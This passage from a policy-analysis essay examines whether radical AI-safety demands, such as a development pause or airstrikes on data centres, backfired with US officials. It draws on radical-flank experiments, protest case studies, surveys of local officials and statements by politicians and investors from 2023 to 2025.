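Radical demands could also backfire because officials believe the warnings behind them. Landau-Taylor (2025) made this argument in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on 31 January, eleven days after Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Advocates tell the government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies. If they persuade it, he argues, the government will drive research and development for military purposes, as it has with every important new technology for a century. Stricter rules on companies would then just move the same work, and probably the same researchers, into government laboratories.

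Landau-Taylor cites what happened when advocates addressed entrepreneurs. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their campaign might speed up the research they feared, and both agreed that it might. He admits that he and others had pictured a race between nations, but the competition that followed was between American companies.

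The argument is weakest where it moves from entrepreneurs to governments. An entrepreneur who hears that AI will be enormously powerful may reasonably see a business opportunity. An official who accepts the whole warning, including the claim that nobody can control the technology, has no reason to race for it, since winning would be as fatal as losing. The argument therefore holds only if officials believe the claim about power but ignore the one about control, and if they learned about AI's power mainly from the advocates. By 2025 they could have learned about it from company executives, from investors or from using ChatGPT. Trump's statement in September 2026 that he was refusing a slowdown because of the race with China fits this theory, but a government can want to beat China without ever having heard of extinction risk.

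Landau-Taylor's theory also fits the overreach explanation less well than it seems to. In his theory, the warning causes the harm, whatever the size of the demand, so an advocate who talks about superintelligence to win a disclosure law does as much damage as one who does so to win a treaty. The size of the demand matters only because bigger demands need more frightening warnings to justify them, as Leicht found with the briefings on AI and pathogens.

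### Radical tactics and radical aims

Simpson and colleagues ran the two best-known experiments on the radical flank effect, both online. They recruited 1,116 Americans for the first, on animal rights, and 1,656 for the second, on climate change. Each participant read about one activist group, answered questions about it, and then read about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately, which earlier work had not done.

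In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. In the animal rights experiment, the group with radical aims wanted to end all human consumption of animals, and radical activists doused streets and delivery trucks with blood and entrails. The table gives the average support for the second, moderate group in each case.

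| The other group's aims and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Averaged over both kinds of aims, radical tactics by the other group raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the second. Both effects are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. When the other group was violent, participants saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. Radical aims made no detectable difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment.

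The AI maximalists have mostly pursued radical aims by moderate tactics, such as open letters, magazine articles and draft bills, so the third row of the table matches them most closely. The moderates did slightly better in that row than in the first, though the overall effect of aims on support was not statistically significant. Even the airstrikes belong with Yudkowsky's aims rather than his tactics, because he wanted states to be ready to carry them out under a treaty. A survey participant might not make that distinction, and might group him with activists who throw stones.

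Participants saw the change in tactics as larger than the change in aims, which could explain why aims seemed not to matter. In the climate experiment, the change in tactics moved ratings of how radical the first group's tactics were by 46 points out of 100, while the change in aims moved ratings of how radical its aims were by 26. But the radical aims were strong enough to put people off. In the animal rights experiment, the aim of abolishing meat cut support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused, yet people didn't hold this aim against the moderates.

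This result fits poorly with the overreach explanation. If radical aims discredited a whole movement with the public, support for the moderates should have dropped. In the climate experiment, the average effect of radical aims was a gain of about half a point, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of just under three points either way. A large loss is therefore unlikely, at least under these conditions. The result also fits poorly with the claim by some maximalists that asking for more makes the moderates look reasonable, because radical aims brought no clear benefit.

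Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions of their experiments favoured contrast. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made comparison almost unavoidable. With more time in between, they might have carried their impression of the first group over to the second. The experiments also didn't include anyone trying to persuade participants that the two groups were really one. The researchers expect that opponents who persuaded people of this could cancel the benefit and perhaps turn it into a loss.

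### When moderates keep their distance

*They're going too far*, a preprint, reports an Austrian experiment that tested something close to the rejection in the illustrative calculation. Its 1,407 adult participants were chosen to match the population in age, gender and region. The presence of radical climate activists increased support for a more moderate group, but only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. Respondents saw moderates who distanced themselves as less radical and identified with them more.

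The comparison was between rejecting the radicals and endorsing them, but many AI safety groups have done neither and have just pursued their own proposals. The American experiments are a better guide to the effects of staying silent, because the moderate groups in them gained support without commenting on the radicals. Endorsement looks like the main danger, and some people with moderate aims signed the pause letter alongside others who wanted a halt. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with the whole text, but this only weakly distanced the moderates from the radicals.

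*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reported less consistent results. Participants read a fake newspaper article about a protest movement, and in some versions the movement had a radical wing. In the first experiment, 485 people read about a campaign against cuts to sustainable catering at a British university, and the radical wing increased support for the moderates. In the second, 455 people read about an American campaign against fracking, and the radical wing lowered support for the radicals themselves. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

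A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, as summarised in the University of Hamburg's Climate Matters *Study of the month*, found that radicals can strengthen or weaken moderates and seldom leave them unaffected. Many studies found positive effects, but they associated violence with negative ones. The finding on violence conflicts with the American climate experiment, in which stone-throwing helped the moderates. Perhaps people react differently to reading a paragraph about violence than to seeing months of it on the news.

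### When radicals damage the cause

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six experiments on how extreme protest affects the cause itself. The movements studied included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. According to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protests, meaning ones that people see as harmful or highly disruptive, made participants identify less with the cause. The dilemma is that the same protests are good at attracting attention.

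Two of these three researchers, Willer and Feinberg, also worked on the 2022 experiments. The findings are compatible, because a violent group can make itself unpopular and weaken people's attachment to its cause while a peaceful group beside it gains by comparison. The 2022 experiments also found that radical tactics did not change people's answers about animal rights, such as whether they would eat less meat, and found no evidence that the tactics lowered support for climate policies.

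Later studies differ on whether radical tactics reduce support for more than the activists who use them. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of a politically representative sample of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or a blockade in which activists sprayed paint on property. The extreme tactics turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of lower support for the wider climate movement. The title of the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* states the opposite conclusion and extends it to support for climate policies.

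These experiments all concern extreme conduct, so they are poor evidence about a draft bill or a magazine article. None tests a demand to pause or ban AI. Most people also had some opinion about animals, abortion or the climate before the researchers asked. In 2023 far fewer had an opinion about frontier models, and someone who first hears of AI safety through a call for airstrikes may have no moderate group in mind for comparison.

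### Just Stop Oil and its neighbours

Real protests last longer than laboratory experiments and face real opponents. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab knew about the plan in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

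People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth, but the coefficients were small (0.14 for identifying with the group and 0.09 for supporting it). Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so if the coefficients are in scale points, the protests would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The United Nations climate summit COP27 overlapped with the protests and is an obvious candidate explanation for the rest.

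Social Change Lab argues that the summit can't explain the whole pattern, because awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since people who followed the news closely that week could have learned more about both groups. The policy result is also discouraging for the radicals. If anything, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, though the difference could easily be chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with sceptics becoming less supportive of these policies and sympathisers more supportive.

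Just Stop Oil is a more useful comparison for AI than most because politicians took a close interest in it. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) followed the group from 2022 to 2025 in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*. Its main demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, was also the policy of the opposition Labour Party. Conservative ministers deliberately used this overlap to discredit Labour by association. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" while defending new licences, and hostile newspapers repeated the connection.

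It seems to have worked for a while. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed one, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters, mostly because Conservative voters had changed their minds. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments about energy security were a more likely cause than the protests. In their own survey of 250 people, 83 per cent had heard of Just Stop Oil but only 17 people could state its demand reasonably accurately, so few can have been reacting to the demand. By February 2025 supporters of a ban outnumbered opponents again. Labour, by then in government, kept its policy of banning new licences.

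The association therefore helped the Conservatives attack Labour but did not make Labour abandon the policy. The equivalent in American AI policy would be a White House that quotes Yudkowsky to oppose a disclosure bill while the bill's sponsors keep pursuing it. Conservative ministers also cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher laws against protest. Berglund and colleagues consider this a possible harm to other activists, though public support for stricter policing of protest had begun to grow before Just Stop Oil appeared.

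### Left and right in Germany

In the American experiments, Republicans and Democrats reacted to the radicals in much the same way, but in Germany, readers of left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers reacted differently. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from four left-leaning and four right-leaning news outlets. The moderates were Fridays for Future, known for authorised marches, and the radicals were Last Generation, known for blocking roads. A language model rated each text's stance on Fridays for Future, from strongly against to strongly in favour, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against human ratings.

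Support for any group changes over time, so the researchers compared the effect of news about the radicals, Last Generation, with the effect of news about the moderates, Fridays for Future. In comments on left-leaning outlets, whose readers were likely to be friendly to the moderates, ten more articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days raised the odds of a more favourable view of Fridays for Future by 7 per cent. Ten more articles about Fridays for Future lowered those odds by 10 per cent, apparently because readers grew tired of the subject. In comments on right-leaning outlets, whose readers were likely to oppose the moderates, articles about Last Generation lowered the odds by 5 per cent, while articles about Fridays for Future raised them by 4 per cent.

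These effects did not last. Over longer periods, the researchers found no general benefit to the moderates, and on left-leaning outlets the radicals slowed the growth of support. Every 100 articles about Fridays for Future raised the odds of a favourable comment by 14 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for every 100 about Last Generation.

If American conservatives react to AI maximalists as right-leaning German commenters reacted to Last Generation, the maximalists could have hurt moderate proposals among Republicans, who took power in 2025, while helping them among Democrats. This is a plausible reading of the overreach explanation, but AI was much less partisan in 2023 than climate change was in Germany. People who comment on newspaper articles are also unusually opinionated, and Mayrhofer and colleagues warn against treating them as representative.

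### From survey participants to legislators

Experiments on the public can show that psychological mechanisms such as contrast and guilt by association exist, and there is no obvious reason why legislators would not be affected by them too. Public opinion also matters to legislators because they want to win elections. If radical demands had made voters dislike every kind of AI safety measure, legislators would have had a reason to back away from these measures regardless of their own views. The experiments give little sign that radical aims have this effect on voters.

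But most participants were rating organisations rather than policies. In the American experiments, support for a moderate group increased, as did willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions. On climate policies, the researchers report only that they found no loss of support, and in the British survey greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for such policies. Greater support for a moderate AI safety group may therefore not lead senators to vote for its bill.

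The size of the effects is also hard to translate into political outcomes. A shift of 0.14 standard deviations would move only five or six people in every 100 across the midpoint of a bell-shaped distribution. That is enough to matter in an election, but a bill in committee may depend on one chair, and an average over a thousand participants is almost useless for predicting what one person will do. The participants read two short descriptions, one after the other, and had nothing to lose by their answers, whereas the chair may have heard about the radical demand a dozen times over two years, mostly from people paid to connect it with the bill.

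Legislators who create a new agency also have to consider whether it will later expand, which survey participants needn't do when they rate a group's appeal on a seven-point scale. Suspicion that a modest bill is the first step to a ban could therefore be stronger among legislators than surveys of the public suggest. Legislators could also be better at telling advocacy groups apart, since their staff meet these groups regularly, and that would help the moderates.

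A more direct test would give legislators' staff the same AI disclosure bill. Some would read only the bill, some would first read an ally's call for a shutdown, and others would first read both that call and the moderates' rejection of it. The staff would then say how they would advise their employer to vote and how likely they thought the bill was to lead to a ban. State legislatures would suit this test better than Congress. Most congressional staff who work on AI have probably heard the radical demands already, so those who read only the bill would not be an unexposed comparison group.

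## What officials said and did from 2023 to mid-2025

Until somebody runs such a test, the best evidence about federal officials is the public record. It shows what governments did after the first maximalist demands, when they did it, and what reasons officials gave when they turned against AI safety.

### The months after the pause letter

Yudkowsky's article came up at a White House press briefing within a day, on 30 March 2023. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the people behind the pause letter wanted. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had already addressed many of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles from October 2022. Doocy then read out Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite pause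 "literally everyone on Earth will die", and people in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre said again that a "comprehensive process" was under way, thanked Doocy for the drama and moved on.

Doocy did not mention the airstrikes, and neither does Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, which quotes the prediction and the call for a worldwide moratorium. The story also quotes two senators, Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Gary Peters, who were both open to some oversight of AI. Yudkowsky's warning evidently sounded absurd to some people who heard it that day, but nobody used it as an argument against regulating AI.

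Legislators in Europe were more receptive. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit* reported that on 17 April the two lead negotiators on the AI Act called for a global summit on AI. Twelve members of the European Parliament, from five political groups, signed the letter making the call. They disagreed with some of the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted what they called its "core message", that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They did not endorse the six-month halt, but promised to write rules for foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many purposes) into the Act, which was designed around specific high-risk uses. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the negotiators, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News, but still took it as a signal that politicians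 should pay attention.

Believers in the Overton window would predict roughly this, since the legislators rejected a radical demand and moved towards a moderate one in the same document. But the pause letter may have contributed little to that move. The EU's national governments had already proposed rules for general-purpose AI in December 2022, and the twelve members wrote that they had rethought their work because powerful AI had arrived and the public had access to it.

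In June 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, announced a framework for AI policy. He thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for the subject, so he organised a series of closed forums (Miller 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). At the first, on 13 September, he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. According to the Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*, everyone present, most of them heads of technology companies, raised a hand.

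Schumer devoted the eighth forum, on 6 December, to "doomsday scenarios". His guests included Malo Bourgon, chief executive of Yudkowsky's institute. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) thanks Schumer, another Democrat and two Republicans for the invitation, then argues that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI systems. Axios (2023) reported that the other guests included an official from the trade union federation AFL-CIO and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

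In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) began with the pause letter, which he said "we all remember". He wanted a sober discussion of "what guardrails, if any" the government should put in place. He told his guests that AI was less benign than electricity but, in most of its uses, less dangerous than nuclear power. Afterwards he told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than many of the experts who warn about the end of civilisation, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*.

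Two Republican senators put their names to the invitation to the head of Yudkowsky's institute, which came eight months after the article about airstrikes. The invitation does not imply agreement, but senators who feared guilt by association would probably not have sent it.

The two largest government initiatives of 2023 had come a few weeks earlier. Biden's executive order of 30 October used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but it did not require them to get permission. Two days later at Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

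Official attention to AI safety grew after the first maximalist demands, and most of what governments did was moderate. The demands may not have caused the increase. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the pause letter, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT. In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies also signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war but asked for no particular policy. Politicians may have been responding to any of these. But if the demands repelled officials in 2023, the effect was too weak to stop support from rising.

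### Local officials before and after

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-wave survey of elected officials in American counties, towns and cities, with 524 respondents in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The second wave began at least a month after the pause letter and the TIME article.

| Officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
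|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Support rose by 18 points overall. Chance alone could plausibly produce a change of about six points in samples of this size, so the rise is almost certainly real. Support rose most among Republicans, and the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16. The opposite should have happened if the overreach explanation is right and maximalist demands put Republicans off quickly.

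The officials also became more pessimistic. In 2022 they were evenly divided on whether AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be good or bad, but by 2023 pessimists outnumbered optimists by 55 per cent to 22. Their most common fears for the next few decades were fairly ordinary. Across the two waves, 83 per cent expected more surveillance and 69 per cent more misinformation. On policy, 80 per cent favoured stricter data privacy rules and 72 per cent favoured rules to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and an official could hold all of these views without any exposure to Yudkowsky's arguments.

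Hatz and colleagues can't determine what caused the change, though they note that many analysts credit ChatGPT. The survey also provides little evidence about Washington. More than half of the officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to do so. Such officials can agree that the government should regulate AI without having to act on it, whereas a senator who agrees may have to vote on a bill. The survey ended in June 2023, so it can't show whether Republicans changed their minds again before 2025.

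Legislators did introduce more bills. According to counts cited by Hatz and colleagues, the number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and passed 14. Most of these bills had nothing to do with extreme risks.

### The gap before the turn

Trump revoked Biden's order 22 months after the pause letter. That gap is long enough that the overreach explanation needs an intervening cause. Weiss-Blatt points to the bills of 2024, which turned vague alarm into specific rules. SB 1047 reached the California legislature in February of that year, and the Center for AI Policy announced its model bill in April.

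But Trump had already promised, at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, to cancel Biden's order on his first day in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. In July 2024 the Republican Party put the repeal in its platform, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. The bills of 2024 came too late to influence Trump's decision to revoke the order, though they may have made other Republicans more willing to support it. The pause letter, the TIME article and Altman's request for licensing all came before the rally, so they could have influenced Trump, but his complaint was about censorship.

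The executive branch changed course mostly because voters replaced its officials, rather than because officials changed their minds. Biden's administration kept the order until its last day, and the change of officials would have happened even if nobody had ever proposed a halt. The overreach explanation would still have some force if maximalist demands had shaped the new officials' views before they took office. Their own statements are the obvious place to look for evidence of that.

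### The reasons officials gave

The best evidence for the overreach explanation comes from Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. At a hearing in September 2023, he complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" and said that the Biden administration and some colleagues had embraced doomsday scenarios to justify more regulation. "Instead of riling fears and pausing AI development," he said, "let's pause before we regulate." He listed licensing and a new agency among the "extremely onerous" proposals in his statement, which the committee published as *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*.

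Within six months of the pause letter, Cruz was using two maximalist demands as arguments against AI rules. But safety campaigners were not alone in wanting the licensing he attacked. Altman had asked for it, and Cruz's fellow Republican Josh Hawley had published a licensing plan with Blumenthal only days before the hearing. Cruz also had reasons for opposing AI rules that predated calls for a pause. He wanted Congress to treat AI as it had treated the internet in the 1990s, and he said he had been warning against ceding AI leadership to China since 2016, when he held the first congressional hearing on AI.

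In July 2024 Cruz still talked about "hysterical, doomsday prophecies", but he was mostly attacking milder measures. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, he criticized "supposedly-optional" best practices and guidance, and said that officials' talk of bias and misinformation was code for policing speech. Later that month, in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their products, and that their companies place former employees in government to write rules that protect those companies from competition. He called this "regulatory capture". If he believed it, he objected to the warnings because he thought they were a sales pitch, not because the remedies were too drastic.

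By May 2025 Cruz chaired the committee and opposed nearly every measure. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that he blamed Biden's order for inspiring audits, risk assessments and certification schemes in the states. He called standards a "code word for regulation" and compared guidance documents to something out of Orwell. He said the bureaucracy these would create was "a wolf in sheep's clothing". His remarks reflect the suspicion that a modest measure is the first step to a severe one, but the severe measure he had in mind seems to have been European-style regulation, with no mention of a halt.

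Vance's main worry was also capture by large companies. Axios (2024) reported that at the July 2024 hearing he said he was sceptical of AI regulation because it would entrench incumbents. He had noticed that the people warning Congress about terrible dangers were often heads of companies that already led the field. He had been a technology investor before becoming a critic of Big Tech, and his position on AI was consistent with his earlier complaints, described by Roll Call (2024), that social media companies were silencing people for their politics.

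Vance, by then vice president, said in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He wanted growth and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He repeated his suspicion of incumbents who ask for safety rules, promised that American AI would not become a tool of censorship, and criticised foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology firms (Fortune, 2025). He clearly meant to reject AI safety as a theme for summits, but he didn't mention the pause letter, airstrikes or licences.

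In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. David Sacks, an investor whom Trump had appointed as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X on 27 January that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order. He said the order had hamstrung American companies regardless of whether China would do the same to its own. That August he attacked what he called the "Doomer narratives" for predicting a sudden leap to superhuman AI that had not happened.

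Some Republicans with influence over AI policy were less hostile. In December 2024 a House task force with twelve members from each party, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, published a report on AI. The members recommended that Congress proceed in small steps and rely mainly on existing regulators, such as those for medicine and finance. They found little evidence so far to justify restricting open models. The task force in effect rejected licensing for frontier models but supported moderate regulation, and Republicans signed the report a month before Trump took office.

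| Source | Date | Maximalist demands mentioned | Main reasons for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz | September 2023 | Pause, licensing | China, Europe, start-ups, federal overreach |
| Cruz | July 2024 | Permission from officials, in general terms | China, Europe, Biden's actions, censorship, capture |
| Vance | July 2024 | None | Capture |
| House task force | December 2024 | None in its guiding principles | Innovation, existing regulators, limited knowledge |
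| Sacks | January 2025 | None | China, Biden's order |
| Vance | February 2025 | None | Growth, foreign regulation, censorship, capture |
| Cruz | May 2025 | SB 1047 | Biden's order, Europe, China, start-ups |

None of these officials cited the proposals for airstrikes or strict liability, although both would have been easy to attack. Only Cruz clearly used maximalist demands as an argument, most directly in 2023, when his party controlled neither the Senate nor the White House. By the time of the turn against AI safety, officials were mostly complaining about Biden, Europe and China.

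### How far to trust the stated reasons

Sacks's post, for example, cites DeepSeek's R1, which cannot have caused Trump to revoke the order. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, which Trump had promised 13 months earlier. Competition with China may still have mattered to him from the start.

Cruz's use of the pause could be similar. Someone who wanted no new regulator in 2016 would have opposed one in 2023 whatever the safety movement had asked for, and the call to halt AI development gave him a convenient example. His words would then be evidence that maximalist demands are useful in a speech, as Weiss-Blatt and other critics had already found, but not that the demands changed anyone's position. The demands could still have done some damage, because a senator with a good example may persuade undecided colleagues, who would not necessarily repeat the example themselves.

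For the same reason, Vance's silence about airstrikes doesn't prove that the idea had no effect on him. A politician who distrusts both Big Tech and AI campaigners has more to gain from attacking Big Tech, because voters have heard of it. He could also read an extreme article, conclude that the whole subject attracts cranks, never think about the article again, and two years later sincerely give another reason for his view.

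A change in what someone supports is better evidence than the reason they give for it. By this standard, the records of Cruz, Vance and Sacks provide little support for the overreach explanation. Cruz was hostile from the beginning and became more so, and the known statements of Vance and Sacks don't show that either ever supported AI safety rules and then abandoned them.

### Investors and the White House

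Maximalist demands could also have affected policy indirectly, by alarming investors who then used their money and influence. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, is the main example. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he complained that believers in AI risk wanted extreme restrictions, ranging from a ban on development to airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war. The essay appeared less than three months after the TIME article and is a much clearer reaction to it than any of the officials' statements.

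Andreessen gives another reason for his turn to Trump, however. He told the Free Press in December 2024 that he and his partner, Ben Horowitz, had met with Biden officials that spring. By his account, the officials told them not to fund AI start-ups, because the government would allow only two or three large companies to develop the technology, and would protect those companies from competition and control what they did. When he objected that universities everywhere taught the mathematics behind AI, the officials supposedly answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to mathematics. He found this horrifying, and he announced his support for Trump that July.

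Officials from Biden's White House dispute this account, and no public transcript exists to settle the matter. The administration's published policy was quite different from what the account describes. Biden's order told federal agencies to promote competition in AI and help small developers. In July 2024, a few months after the meetings, a Commerce Department agency recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. Even at the Senate forum on doomsday scenarios, Schumer had concluded that competition among open-source developers could help with safety if the leading companies built their models suitably (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*).

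An official may have speculated about a future in which only a few companies could afford to build frontier models, and Andreessen may have heard this as a plan. Or some officials may have privately wanted more control than the administration ever proposed. In either case, the best-known maximalists had not asked for the policy he describes. Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build such models, and the Center for AI Policy wanted any company to be able to apply for a permit. A strict licensing system might have left only a few large companies in business, but this would have been a side effect.

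Andreessen and Horowitz had other complaints about Biden, including his treatment of cryptocurrency companies and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of assets the owner has not yet sold). For a venture capitalist, that tax alone might have been reason enough to switch sides. Their story is good evidence that fear of AI regulation moved some influential people towards Trump. It is weaker evidence that maximalist demands caused the fear, though the 2023 essay suggests they contributed.

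### A strict bill from Republican senators

On 19 December 2024, six weeks after Trump's election, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act with two Democrats and an independent. The bill proposed strict AI rules, which suggests that maximalist demands had not made such rules unacceptable to all Republicans.

The senators wanted to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber operations. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have to test it with an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The office could then take up to 90 days to review the model's safeguards. If it found that the model's chemical,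 biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security were not sufficiently mitigated, it could prohibit the release. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and a company that broke the Act's other rules could be fined up to a million dollars a day. The bill was maximalist because it let the government block a release and included criminal penalties, but it was much milder than the Center for AI Policy's. Training did not require a permit. In the summary in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Hassan's office, the sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" and compared the reviews to those of CFIUS, the government committee that screens foreign investments for national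 security risks.

The sponsors talked about terrorists and foreign adversaries and didn't mention AI escaping human control. Moran said that the bill would let innovators keep their edge over America's adversaries. Four of the five senators had already published a framework in April 2024. Senator Reed's office said in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that it covered the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models. The senators kept working on it while SB 1047 was at its most controversial.

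Two Republicans are not many, and Romney, a prominent critic of Trump who was about to retire, had little to fear from his party. Moran had more to lose. The bill's fate is not informative, because the Congress ended two weeks after the bill was introduced and no committee had time to consider it. But at least some Republicans thought in December 2024 that they could put "safety" in the name of a new federal office and defend it as a way of beating foreign rivals.

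### Other causes of the turn

The change of party explains the shift in federal policy in January 2025 better than any theory about the safety movement. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the same day as dozens of his other orders, most of them unrelated to technology, and would probably have revoked it even if it had been popular with the industry. Republicans also objected to parts of the order that safety advocates had not particularly asked for, such as its provisions on discrimination. But the change of party does not explain why Republicans went on to oppose voluntary standards and testing, which many of them could have kept under another name.

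Differences between countries also suggest that domestic politics mattered more than the demands. Politicians around the world could read the pause letter and the TIME article, so if the demands had repelled officials, they should have done so outside the United States too. Yet at the Paris summit scores of countries, including European ones and China, signed a declaration in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, according to Fortune. The United States and Britain refused. European support was weakening too. That same week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability. But only the new government in Washington set out to reverse its predecessor's policy.

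The role of competition with China is harder to assess. Cruz had raised it in 2016, and Biden's administration was concerned enough to restrict sales of advanced chips to China while also supporting AI safety. So fear of China doesn't by itself make officials oppose safety measures. DeepSeek's success probably made competition a more persuasive argument against them, because it suggested that the American lead was small, and delay looks riskier when a rival is close behind.

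Industry lobbying also grew quickly. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted more than 450 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022. Their aims differed, and some were safety groups, but far more were businesses. When Cruz promised a light touch in May 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) publicly agreed the same day and offered to work with him. Cruz already held this view, so lobbying probably worked mainly by encouraging officials who agreed with the industry or by swaying those who had no firm view.

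The companies' position had also changed. Two years after asking the Senate for licensing, Altman told Cruz's committee that making developers get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". He said federal standards might help but were not necessary. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a partly satirical account, Zvi Mowshowitz counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk and none of extinction. He guessed that Altman was looking after his business and adapting to the mood in Washington. If so, Altman's reversal was partly a result of the political turn. It also deprived senators who still wanted licensing of their most useful witness.

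## What people who lobby officials report

The public record leaves out the private meetings in which officials and their staff decide which advocates to take seriously. Several people who attend such meetings have written about them and disagree about whether radical demands do any harm. Most were also defending a strategy they favoured or raising money for one.

### Radical ideas and annoying meetings

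In 2024 Trevor Levin, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety groups, argued on an online forum that advocates relied too much on the Overton window. He thought they forgot that a radical proposal can make the people behind it and their allies look unreasonable. Policymakers have little time, so they judge an idea quickly by how credible its backers seem and how many others agree with it. Levin believed effective groups in Washington mostly look for small wins, which do some good on their own and leave less to ask for later. He admitted he knew of little systematic evidence on either side.

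A commenter with long experience of Washington disagreed about Congress, where they thought large requests had an advantage over small ones. Congress passes so few bills that the successful ones tend to be either sweeping laws or huge must-pass packages.

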